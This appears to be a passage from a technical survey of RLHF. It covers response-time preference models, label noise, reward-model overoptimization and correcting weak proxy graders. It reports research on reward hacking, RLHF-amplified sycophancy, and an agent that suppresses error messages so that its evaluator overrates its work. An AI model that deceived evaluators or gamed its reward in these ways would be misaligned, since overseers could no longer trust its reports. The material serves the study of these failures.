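Engineers can also record how long people take to choose, which requires almost no extra effort. Psychologists often describe such choices with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence builds up with some randomness as a person compares two options, but on average it drifts toward the one they prefer. The person chooses when the evidence reaches one of two barriers. A strong preference makes the evidence drift faster, so the person usually chooses sooner.

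If d is the reward difference and a is the distance to each barrier, then:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad)) and average decision time = (a / d) × tanh(ad)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as ad grows. With a = 0.5, the first formula is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. People then choose A 99.8% of the time when the difference is 6 and practically always when it is 12. A hundred choices at each difference would look almost the same, but the average decision takes half as long when the difference is 12.

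*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find a person's favorite option within a fixed amount of time. In its setting, a preference-based bandit, a system repeatedly picks two options and asks the person to choose between them. The average choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) divided by the average decision time equals d/a, so the system can estimate the rewards by linear regression.

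In one study, researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated further choices. The system picked the wrong favorite less often when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when preferences were weak. But the drift-diffusion model generated the simulated choices, so these results don't show how well the method works with live participants.

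An even pair is about 5.3 times as informative per comparison as a 95-to-5 pair. But according to the formula, it takes about 1.6 times as long to decide, so it is only about 3.2 times as informative per second. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that systems using only choices did worse when they concentrated on close pairs. Close pairs are also hard to identify before the system knows the person's preferences.

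*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to neural-network reward models, using a loss that limits the damage from errors in the estimated decision times. On a dataset of generated images, training with this loss recovered rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, but both the choices and the times were simulated.

Response time may also help when people disagree. Suppose 60% of students prefer A by 3 points and 40% prefer B by 6. The average preference favors B by 0.6 points, but about 57% of the students' choices are for A, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices favors A. The students who prefer B take only a little over half as long to decide as those who prefer A, which shows that their preference is stronger.

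Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier. They tested the method on recorded choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Choices alone already scored 0.993 to 0.994 on a measure where 1 means a perfect match in direction, which left little room for improvement, and the method scored about 0.998. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that a model can't always adapt to a new person's preferences from examples of their choices alone, but can if it is also given their response times.

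The results are weaker for people judging answers from language models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) assumes only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one person. With simulated response times, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry model while using only 61% to 83% as much data. But on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 crowdworkers, response times didn't help.

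In MultiPref, people took longer over longer texts, with a typical correlation of 0.47. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among the four people who judged each pair as a stand-in for strength of preference, and it had almost no correlation with response time (−0.05). Ranking the comparisons by agreement instead of response time raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 3 percentage points. The crowdworkers also had to rate and explain their choices, which may have obscured any link between time and preference. Response time might work better with a simpler task, and it doesn't require several people to judge each pair, as measuring agreement does.

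### When speed means inattention

A person may also choose quickly because they aren't paying attention. The drift-diffusion model represents this as a low barrier (a). Suppose the reward for A is higher by 1. With a = 0.5, people choose A 73% of the time. A careless worker with a = 0.1 chooses A only 55% of the time and takes about 4% as long. A system that assumed a = 0.5 for everyone would infer from the worker's speed that the reward difference was about 50.

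Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in MultiPref. When they compared response times across all crowdworkers, the reward model did worse on MultiPref's own test data than one trained with random rankings. Comparing response times only within each worker removes steady differences in speed between workers, but not the effect of someone getting tired or bored. Li and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable responses.

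A cheaper check is to show the same person the same pair again later. Someone with a strong preference will nearly always repeat the choice, while the careless worker in the example will reverse it about half the time. Engineers can also discard choices made too quickly for anyone to have read both summaries.

A student who reads both summaries and quickly prefers the fluent one will pass these checks, even if an hour with the sources would change the student's mind. Response time depends on the evidence the student notices while choosing, so a missed error doesn't slow the choice. A method that gives more weight to quick choices would then count this mistake more than a hesitant but correct choice.

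## What the mathematics says about errors in judgment

The damage from people's wrong choices depends on the pattern of those errors. The consequences range from spending more on labels to ending up with a policy that settles on the wrong output.

### Random mistakes

Suppose 80% of students prefer summary A to summary B, but a fifth of all clicks land on the wrong button. The software records a choice of A when a student prefers A and clicks correctly, or prefers B and misclicks, so A's share is:

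0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Suppose a person would choose A over B with probability 0.80, but random errors flip 20% of choices. A is then recorded as the choice with probability 0.68, so most recorded choices still favor A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, which falls from log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75. In general, a flip rate of ε multiplies a choice probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. No pair changes order as long as ε is below one half and the same for every pair.

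The smaller difference changes what the policy learns. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and the penalty strength τ is 0.5, the best policy chooses A over B 94% of the time with the true difference and 82% with the smaller one. Engineers can offset much of this with a weaker penalty, but not all, because flips shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. Say B is better than a third summary, C, by 1.39. The true difference between A and C is then 2.77, but the recorded choices imply 1.18, which is less than the sum of the recorded differences for the other two pairs, 0.75 each. No three rewards fit all three comparisons, so the reward model can only fit them approximately.

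Random flips also make it necessary to collect more labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bound the error of a policy trained on n comparisons with a corrected form of DPO. If the policy has d parameters to learn, the bound is proportional to:

1 / (1 − 2ε) × √(d / n)

When 20% of choices are flipped, keeping the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons as when none are. It takes 25 times as many at 40%, and at 50% the choices carry no information.

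Their correction replaces the usual loss for a comparison with:

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, and a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the record shows A and 1.65 when it shows B. For a student who prefers A, the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same loss as without misclicks. The correction requires knowing the flip rate, which engineers have to estimate in practice.

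Simulations offer some evidence that noise averages out. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend their theory predicts still held, though a little less closely. Their theorem for noisy labels requires more comparisons, and they suspect the same is true in practice. Noise can still be harmful when labels are limited. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 10% increase in flipped preferences led to a 30% drop in the trained model's win rate.

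### Mistakes that depend on the output

Xu and colleagues argue that a single flip rate is unrealistic because people make more mistakes with long or difficult text. But some uneven error rates do little harm. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates people who err more often when two outputs are close in quality. Their chance of choosing correctly is the logistic function of the quality gap times a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry model with every reward difference multiplied by that constant, so the outputs keep the same order.

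Noise can also vary between prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that choices then reveal only the quality gap divided by the noise level. A gap of 2 on a confusing prompt with noise level 2 produces the same 73% majority as a gap of 1 on a clear prompt with noise level 1. The reward model still ranks the better answer to each prompt higher, but it underestimates the quality gap on the confusing prompt.

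Errors can change how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt when some kinds of answers have higher error rates than others. Suppose A is a long technical summary and B is a short simple one. Students compare each of them with a third summary, C, and the true rewards are 1.39 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A is hard to judge, so 35% of choices between A and C are flipped, compared with 5% of those between B and C. A then beats C 59% of the time, which implies a reward of 0.36. B beats C 71% of the time, which implies 0.89. The reward model ranks B above A, even though most students made the right choice in both comparisons and no student is biased toward short summaries.

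Comparing A directly with B could correct this, but a reward model has to score many outputs that nobody has compared directly. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the responses' length, how well a language model predicts the text, and the current reward gap. They update these estimates along with the policy. If the estimated rate for a pair is above one half, training can treat the recorded choice as evidence for the opposite one.

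The method assumes that people's real preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that mistakes come from outside those preferences, for example from distraction or tampering. When an attentive student prefers a fluent summary that is wrong, the label matches the student's real preference, so there is no flipped label to correct.

### Mistakes that evaluators share

Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 points, but students who judge quickly give B an extra 1.0 point for its polish. To them, B looks better by 0.5 points, so they choose A 38% of the time. Without this bias, they would choose A 62% of the time.

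With nine labels, A wins the majority by chance about 22% of the time. With 101 labels, this happens less than 1% of the time, and with 1,001 it practically never does. More labels therefore make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. Correcting for misclicks doesn't help, because even a perfect correction only recovers the students' actual 38% preference for A. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and τ = 0.1, the best policy for this reward model writes B more than 99% of the time.

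*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how a bias of this kind can increase sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, so neither scarce data nor poor training can explain the result. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores. Even light optimization then makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. The effect is small when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because optimization has few such answers to favor.

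They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they used best-of-n selection, sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. These tests show the bias in reward models but don't measure how often people make the same mistake.

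Shapira and colleagues suggest two ways people could produce this bias. Evaluators may like a supportive answer even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's misconception. In the second case, the researchers expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Having someone else judge would then help, unless that person holds the same false belief.

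### Judging from part of the evidence

Someone checking an AI agent's work may see only part of it and have to guess the rest, because much of it happens out of view or would take too long to read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns from such judgments.

In this model, an evaluator sees a record of the agent's work, forms a belief about what happened, and compares outcomes by their expected reward under that belief. The setting is otherwise ideal, with unlimited comparisons from one evaluator who has a fixed goal and whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Standard RLHF then trains the policy to maximize how good its work looks to the evaluator.

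In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that an installation failed or that the agent never tried. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −10, and not trying 0. If the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 40% chance of hiding a failure, the evaluator values it at 0.4 × (−10) = −4, which is better than −5, so RLHF rewards the agent for hiding the failure. RLHF stops rewarding this only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

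Another of their examples shows that being more suspicious doesn't always help. The normal log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A detailed log proves success but is a nuisance to read. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a failed installation is worth −1, and a successful one is worth 5, or 4 with the detailed log.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent value if an empty log suggests a 50% chance of success | Apparent value if it suggests a 90% chance |
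|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 4.4 | 2.15 | 3.95 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The normal log is the best choice, but RLHF doesn't select it. If the evaluator is skeptical, the agent uses the detailed log and wastes the reader's time, and if the evaluator is trusting, the agent doesn't install the software at all.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their setting. An agent's apparent value equals:

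true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that RLHF selects is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the evaluator, then the selected policy has a lower true value and a higher apparent value. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the selected policy more, or underestimate it less, than it does the truly best policy. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which in the example means giving up too much true value to prove success. Both can happen together. The definitions concern what the evaluator comes to believe, and don't require the agent to intend anything.

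The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record and that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy. If the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, the apparent and true values would agree on average. It is unrealistic to expect this of an evaluator who sees only a log.

Engineers could also build the evaluator's limited view into the learning algorithm. In simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the algorithm a correct model of what the evaluator saw and believed, and it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. Even with such a model, no number of comparisons can separate the reward for a successful installation with error suppression from the reward for one without it, because both leave the same log. A learned reward can therefore fit every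 choice perfectly and still encourage the agent to suppress errors.

### Small average errors and bad policies

The important measure of a policy optimized against a reward model is its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy. A small average error on the collected data doesn't guarantee a small regret, because optimization changes which outputs the policy produces, and the reward model may be less accurate on those outputs.

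Suppose a student states a false date, and half of a model's answers agree with it and half correct it. Every correction gets a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0.2, because students slightly prefer them. The remaining tenth also contain an obvious blunder and get −4.6. Agreeing answers therefore average −0.28, so the reward model appears to favor corrections.

With a strong penalty (τ = 10), the share of agreeing answers falls from 50% to 49.5%. With a weaker penalty it rises, to 52% at τ = 1 and 87% at τ = 0.1, where the policy no longer makes the blunder but still agrees. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the best answers of each kind matter more as optimization gets stronger, so the average can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

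They also derive the smallest correction that prevents optimization from increasing agreement. In this example, with τ = 0.1, subtracting about 0.19 from the reward of every agreeing answer would keep the share of such answers at 50%. But software would have to detect agreement reliably, and the policy might learn to agree in ways the software misses.

Gaps in the data can cause large regret too. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves this with an example that can be applied to summaries. Suppose unsourced quotations lower a summary's value by 1 and headings raise it by 0.1. Engineers collect 999 comparisons in which both summaries have unsourced quotations but only one has headings. They collect one comparison in which neither summary has headings and only one has unsourced quotations.

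The person making this last comparison has a 27% chance of choosing the quotations. If they do, the reward model learns that quotations are good, and the policy adds them to every summary, losing at least a full point. Yet the reward model fits nearly all its data well. Even a million comparisons wouldn't help if only one tested quotations.

A more cautious method works here because it scores each option by the lowest value still plausible given the data, so it doesn't rely on the untested benefit of quotations. With enough comparisons, its regret goes to zero. For their guarantee, Chowdhury and colleagues instead assume that the starting policy's outputs cover the relevant features well.

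Rare but very large errors are another danger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy's score as true quality plus an error. The error has a light tail if the probability of larger values falls at least exponentially, as in a normal distribution. Extreme values are much more common when the tail is heavy.

For example, let the probability of an error above x be 1/x². An error above a million then occurs once in a trillion outputs. If a new policy produces such outputs once in 10,000 attempts, its average score rises by at least 100. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model is only about:

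0.0001 × log(100,000,000) = 0.0018

The penalty is therefore tiny, and the other 99.99% of outputs don't need to improve. With a light tail, where the probability of an error above x is e^−x, the same gain in score would require a divergence of about 100.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed and quality is light-tailed, some policies can score arbitrarily high while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, without improving true quality. But if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model raises true quality without limit. Selecting only outputs above a score threshold gives similar results, under somewhat stronger assumptions.

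The light-tail result assumes that error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption probably fails in practice. If misleading summaries tend to be more polished, the error grows as quality falls, and a light tail alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The heavy-tail result proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but training might not find them, and a cap on the reward rules them out.

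They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for text with an extreme score found little to exploit. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of over 13. This suggests that those two models have light-tailed errors, but doesn't establish that others do.

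### Errors that speed up training

These results mostly concern the policy that training would reach if it optimized the reward perfectly. Real training takes time and can get stuck. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that under these conditions a proxy error can be harmful, benign or beneficial. They study policy gradient methods such as PPO, which make outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

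In the simplest version of their model, each output has a number that determines its probability, and training changes that number at a rate of:

output's probability × (output's reward − policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy writes an excellent summary 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time, and each of 79 bad ones 1% of the time. The excellent summary has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8, and each bad one −1, so the average reward is −0.62. Training raises a summary's logit at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent summary and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre summary's logit rises so much faster that the excellent summary at first becomes less likely. Once the policy writes the mediocre summary nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and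 training almost stops.

If the reward model instead mistakenly gives the mediocre summary −1, the average falls to −0.98. Only the excellent summary now scores above the average, so its probability starts to grow immediately. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large if the excellent output is rare enough at the start.

An error that gives an output a reward below the policy's initial average is usually benign, unless the output is one of the best. For example, the policy tends to avoid a bad summary whether its reward is slightly or far below average. Errors on outputs that the starting model almost never writes are also benign in the analysis. Giving a bad output the highest reward is harmful, and giving it a mediocre reward can also slow training.

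This is consistent with the heavy-tail result, in which very rare outputs cause the damage, because the two results use different assumptions. Shang and colleagues limit rewards to between −1 and 1 and consider a fixed amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer an output has to be for their guarantee to apply. Kwa and colleagues put no limit on the reward and ask which policies could achieve a high score, however long it might take to find them.

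The proof of the beneficial case assumes one prompt, exact calculations of how to improve the policy, and outputs with no features in common. When the mediocre and excellent outputs have similar features, learning one can help with learning the other, so the mediocre output may not cause a delay. The policy also has to be able to produce something better, because without the excellent summary, giving the mediocre summary −1 would remove the best one available.

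In experiments training a language model to follow two instructions at once, Shang and colleagues found a similar effect from rewarding partly correct answers. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both instructions could teach it both.

They also found that a proxy's accuracy at ranking outputs only weakly predicted how much language models improved when trained with it. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the measure of true quality. A version of ranking accuracy that ignored mistakes on outputs scoring below the policy's average usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

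### What choices can't reveal

All of these calculations assume a particular error, such as a flip rate of 20% or a bonus of 1.0 for polish. The comparisons used for training often can't show whether the assumption is right. If students choose A over B 38% of the time, A may be better by 0.5 but lose because B gets the 1.0 bonus for polish, or B may be better by 0.5 and the students may have no bias. Both explanations predict the same choices, so adding more students wouldn't show which is correct.

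*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a more extreme version of the problem. Its model gives each rater a trust value, which is negative if the rater consistently chooses the worse output. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The data therefore fit a reward and its opposite equally well, though the two would push a policy in opposite directions. Engineers can choose between them by assuming that a particular rater is reliable, but they need a reason for that assumption from outside the choices.

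For the summaries, a historian could check a sample against the original sources and compare the results with the students' choices. This would show how often the students are wrong and whether they tend to favor polished summaries.

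## Experiments with simulated judges

A historian has time to check only a small sample of summaries, so nobody knows the true quality of most of a policy's summaries. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a simulated judge, a scoring model whose scores they treat as the truth. The judge labels the comparisons used to fit the proxy and later grades the outputs of the policy optimized against that proxy.

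This gold reward model is usually much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this size difference imitates real training, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture completely.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 language models. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized policies against the proxies with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as each policy moved away from the starting model.

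They measured this movement by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Setting the starting model's gold score to zero, they found that two formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. With best-of-n, d depends only on n. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 16 outputs gives a gold score of 0.99, the best of 1,400 gives 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. Gao and colleagues arrived at the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that its predictions were accurate up to 60,000.

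As the proxy got larger, β shrank smoothly, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change it.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

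*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit well for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The gold measure was GPT-4's choices between answers. A quadratic curve in d fit about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

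### Refitting the reward model

In these experiments, the proxy stayed fixed while the policy changed. Engineers often refit the proxy to keep it reliable as the policy improves, though *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that this is expensive and slow.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much refitting would help. Suppose engineers divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and refit the proxy before each one. If every round follows the same curve as the first, the gold score at the end is:

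d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Refitting over k rounds therefore adds a total of β × d × log k. The second round adds 0.69 × β × d, the third 0.41 × β × d, and the fourth 0.29 × β × d. The prediction assumes that each new proxy is as reliable around the current policy as the first proxy was around the starting model. It also leaves α unchanged, so refitting doesn't recover what is lost to independent noise in the proxy's scores.

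The experiments by Wolf and colleagues showed a similar leveling off after three rounds. They don't test the formula directly, though, because in the most successful version the policy was reset to the starting model before each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxies had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. With only one round, over-optimization pushed the gold score below zero once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds with resets, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences.

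Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of constant size. Resetting the policy each round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Prolonged optimization had made its outputs less varied, so a better reward model had fewer alternatives to reward. Refitting the reward model therefore may not fix a policy that has already learned from the old model's errors. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

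Refitting more often might catch those mistakes earlier. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy and a much larger reward model that simulated people's choices. It compared collecting all the choices before training, refitting after every 25,600 choices, and updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.

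Earlier methods with such frequent updates improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to each training signal. If the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B, the signal is normally 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. Adding 0.05 changes these to 0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes B down less.

Their full method also used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the result of collecting 200,000 choices before training. They project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. The simulator chose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Because the same simulator also measured success, the final test could not detect any consistent bias in its choices.

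Fresh outputs help less if the proxy that labels them never changes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies on new pairs of stories throughout, but kept each judge fixed. Some judges chose a story immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold model was a larger judge they had trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs.

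On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak. In one comparison, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961 Elo points (a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess), while the policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold model would rate the policy's stories from its peak above its final ones about 85% of the time.

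A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a policy, as Shang and colleagues found for other reward models. It is less clear that immediate judges are better in general. The gold model was itself an immediate judge, which may have favored proxies of the same kind, and the two kinds of proxy also differed in training method. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different model as the reference, the results were inconclusive.

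### When good judgments are scarce

A model can supply hundreds of thousands of labels at little cost, but a human expert may have time for only a few thousand. Ye and Benton therefore treated expert judgments as scarce and counted every one, asking how much a weak proxy can achieve when a much better judge occasionally corrects it.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic, acted as the expert. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and wrote a detailed plan for the best first experiment, which had to take about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. On both tasks, the expert critiqued each output and then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy was a copy of the small model that did the writing, instructed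 to grade the outputs.

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained the policies directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judgments. The expert's average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. These gains are a demanding standard, but larger ones may have been possible, because Ye and Benton stopped the runs manually when further training made the outputs lose their variety.

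Training against the uncorrected proxy recovered 8% of the gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points) before quality fell. These figures are favorable to the proxy, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find the last checkpoint before the decline, and engineers who relied on the proxy alone wouldn't know when to stop.

#### Correcting the proxy with a rubric

The first way to correct the proxy was to give it better grading instructions:

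1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert grades a sample of them.
2. The expert model reads ten of the outputs with both its own assessments and the proxy's, then writes a rubric to bring the proxy's grades closer to its own. It repeats this to produce 20 rubrics for stories or 10 for plans.
3. The researchers test each rubric on 800 stories or 960 plans that the expert has graded, and keep the three that produce the closest agreement.
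4. The policy trains for 50 steps against the average score from those three rubrics.
5. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If quality has dropped clearly, the process returns to step 1, and otherwise it returns to step 4.

For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert judgments, 50 times fewer than direct training. For plans, they also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer judgments, but the uncorrected proxy had already done slightly better. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. After the policy had trained against one proxy, new rubrics generally couldn't restore the original agreement between proxy and expert.

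Writing a rubric took only ten critiques, so most of the expert's effort went into choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimization. Ye and Benton also tried selecting the ten outputs on which the proxy's grades varied most, or those on which they differed most from the expert's. Neither method made the proxy agree with the expert more than random selection did. Agreement varied more between two rubrics written from the same ten outputs than between the averages for the selection methods. Careful selection might still help when the proxy can learn from thousands of judgments.

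#### Training the proxy on written feedback

The second way was to fine-tune the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores. Ye and Benton began with a large batch of judgments, because training on a small one made the proxy agree with the expert less. They then collected a new batch and fine-tuned the proxy again every few hundred steps of policy training.

For stories, the version that used the most judgments began with 20,000 and added 10,000 in each round. It recovered the whole gain with 3 times fewer judgments than direct training. The version that used the fewest began with 3,000, added 1,500 per round, and recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer judgments than direct training. For plans, starting with either 3,000 or 6,000 judgments was enough to recover the whole gain.

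| How the proxy was corrected | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
| Rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, cheapest version | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, most expensive version | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

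The critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. The scores-only proxy for stories was trained on as many judgments as the most expensive version, but the policy still over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Each refit brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the agreement soon fell again.

They also tried using critiques without scores. The proxy graded each story given the expert's critique, then learned to produce the same assessment without the critique. This again recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as using both critiques and scores for the same number of judgments. Human experts might therefore be able to skip the scores, which they may find harder to give consistently than critiques.

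Another experiment shows the value of judging the policy's newer outputs. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch against the proxy from each successive round. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting model's stories. But training against the first proxy, which had learned only from such stories, didn't recover the whole gain, while training against the second- or third-round proxy did. The later proxies had also learned from more judgments, so their advantage may not come entirely from the newer stories.

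### When the feedback is wrong

In all these experiments, the judge is right by definition, apart from random noise. Li, Mourad and colleagues (2022) instead varied the quality of the feedback given to search engines in *How does Feedback Signal Quality Impact Effectiveness of Pseudo Relevance Feedback*. They gave the search engines passages that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), as if all the passages were relevant. Strong feedback contained only passages graded 2 or 3, moderate feedback only those graded 1, and weak feedback only those graded 0.

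The experiments tested Rocchio's rule with keyword search and with dense retrievers, which search by comparing embeddings. They also tested neural networks trained to produce a new query embedding from the original query and the feedback passages. The table gives results for one set of queries, with three feedback passages per query and DistilBERT as the embedding model. The scores measure the quality of the top ten results, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

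| Search method | No feedback | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords with Rocchio's rule | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Embeddings with Rocchio's rule | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings with a trained network | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With Rocchio's rule, moderate feedback gave worse results than no feedback, even though every passage was somewhat relevant and the original query had more weight than the feedback. A hurried user who marks near misses as relevant could harm results in a similar way. On an older set of queries, however, moderate feedback lowered these scores only slightly.

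The trained network lost the least from bad feedback but also gained the least from good feedback. Training protected the search less well with another embedding model, ANCE, where weak feedback lowered the trained network's score from 0.68 to 0.59 on the same queries.

Some of these changes may come from the feedback passages themselves moving up the list, the effect Harman warned about. Li and colleagues don't describe removing those passages before measuring the results. They also left out mixed feedback, in which some passages are relevant and others aren't. Real users probably give mixed feedback more often than entirely wrong feedback, and the relevant passages might offset some of the harm.

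### What a simulated expert leaves out

A gold model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than a person is. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so results from simulated judges might not carry over to people. The same concern applies to the research plans, where Anthropic trained both the proxy and the expert. This might help explain why the uncorrected proxy did so much better on plans than on stories, but Haiku 4.5 is also more capable than Qwen3-8B, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

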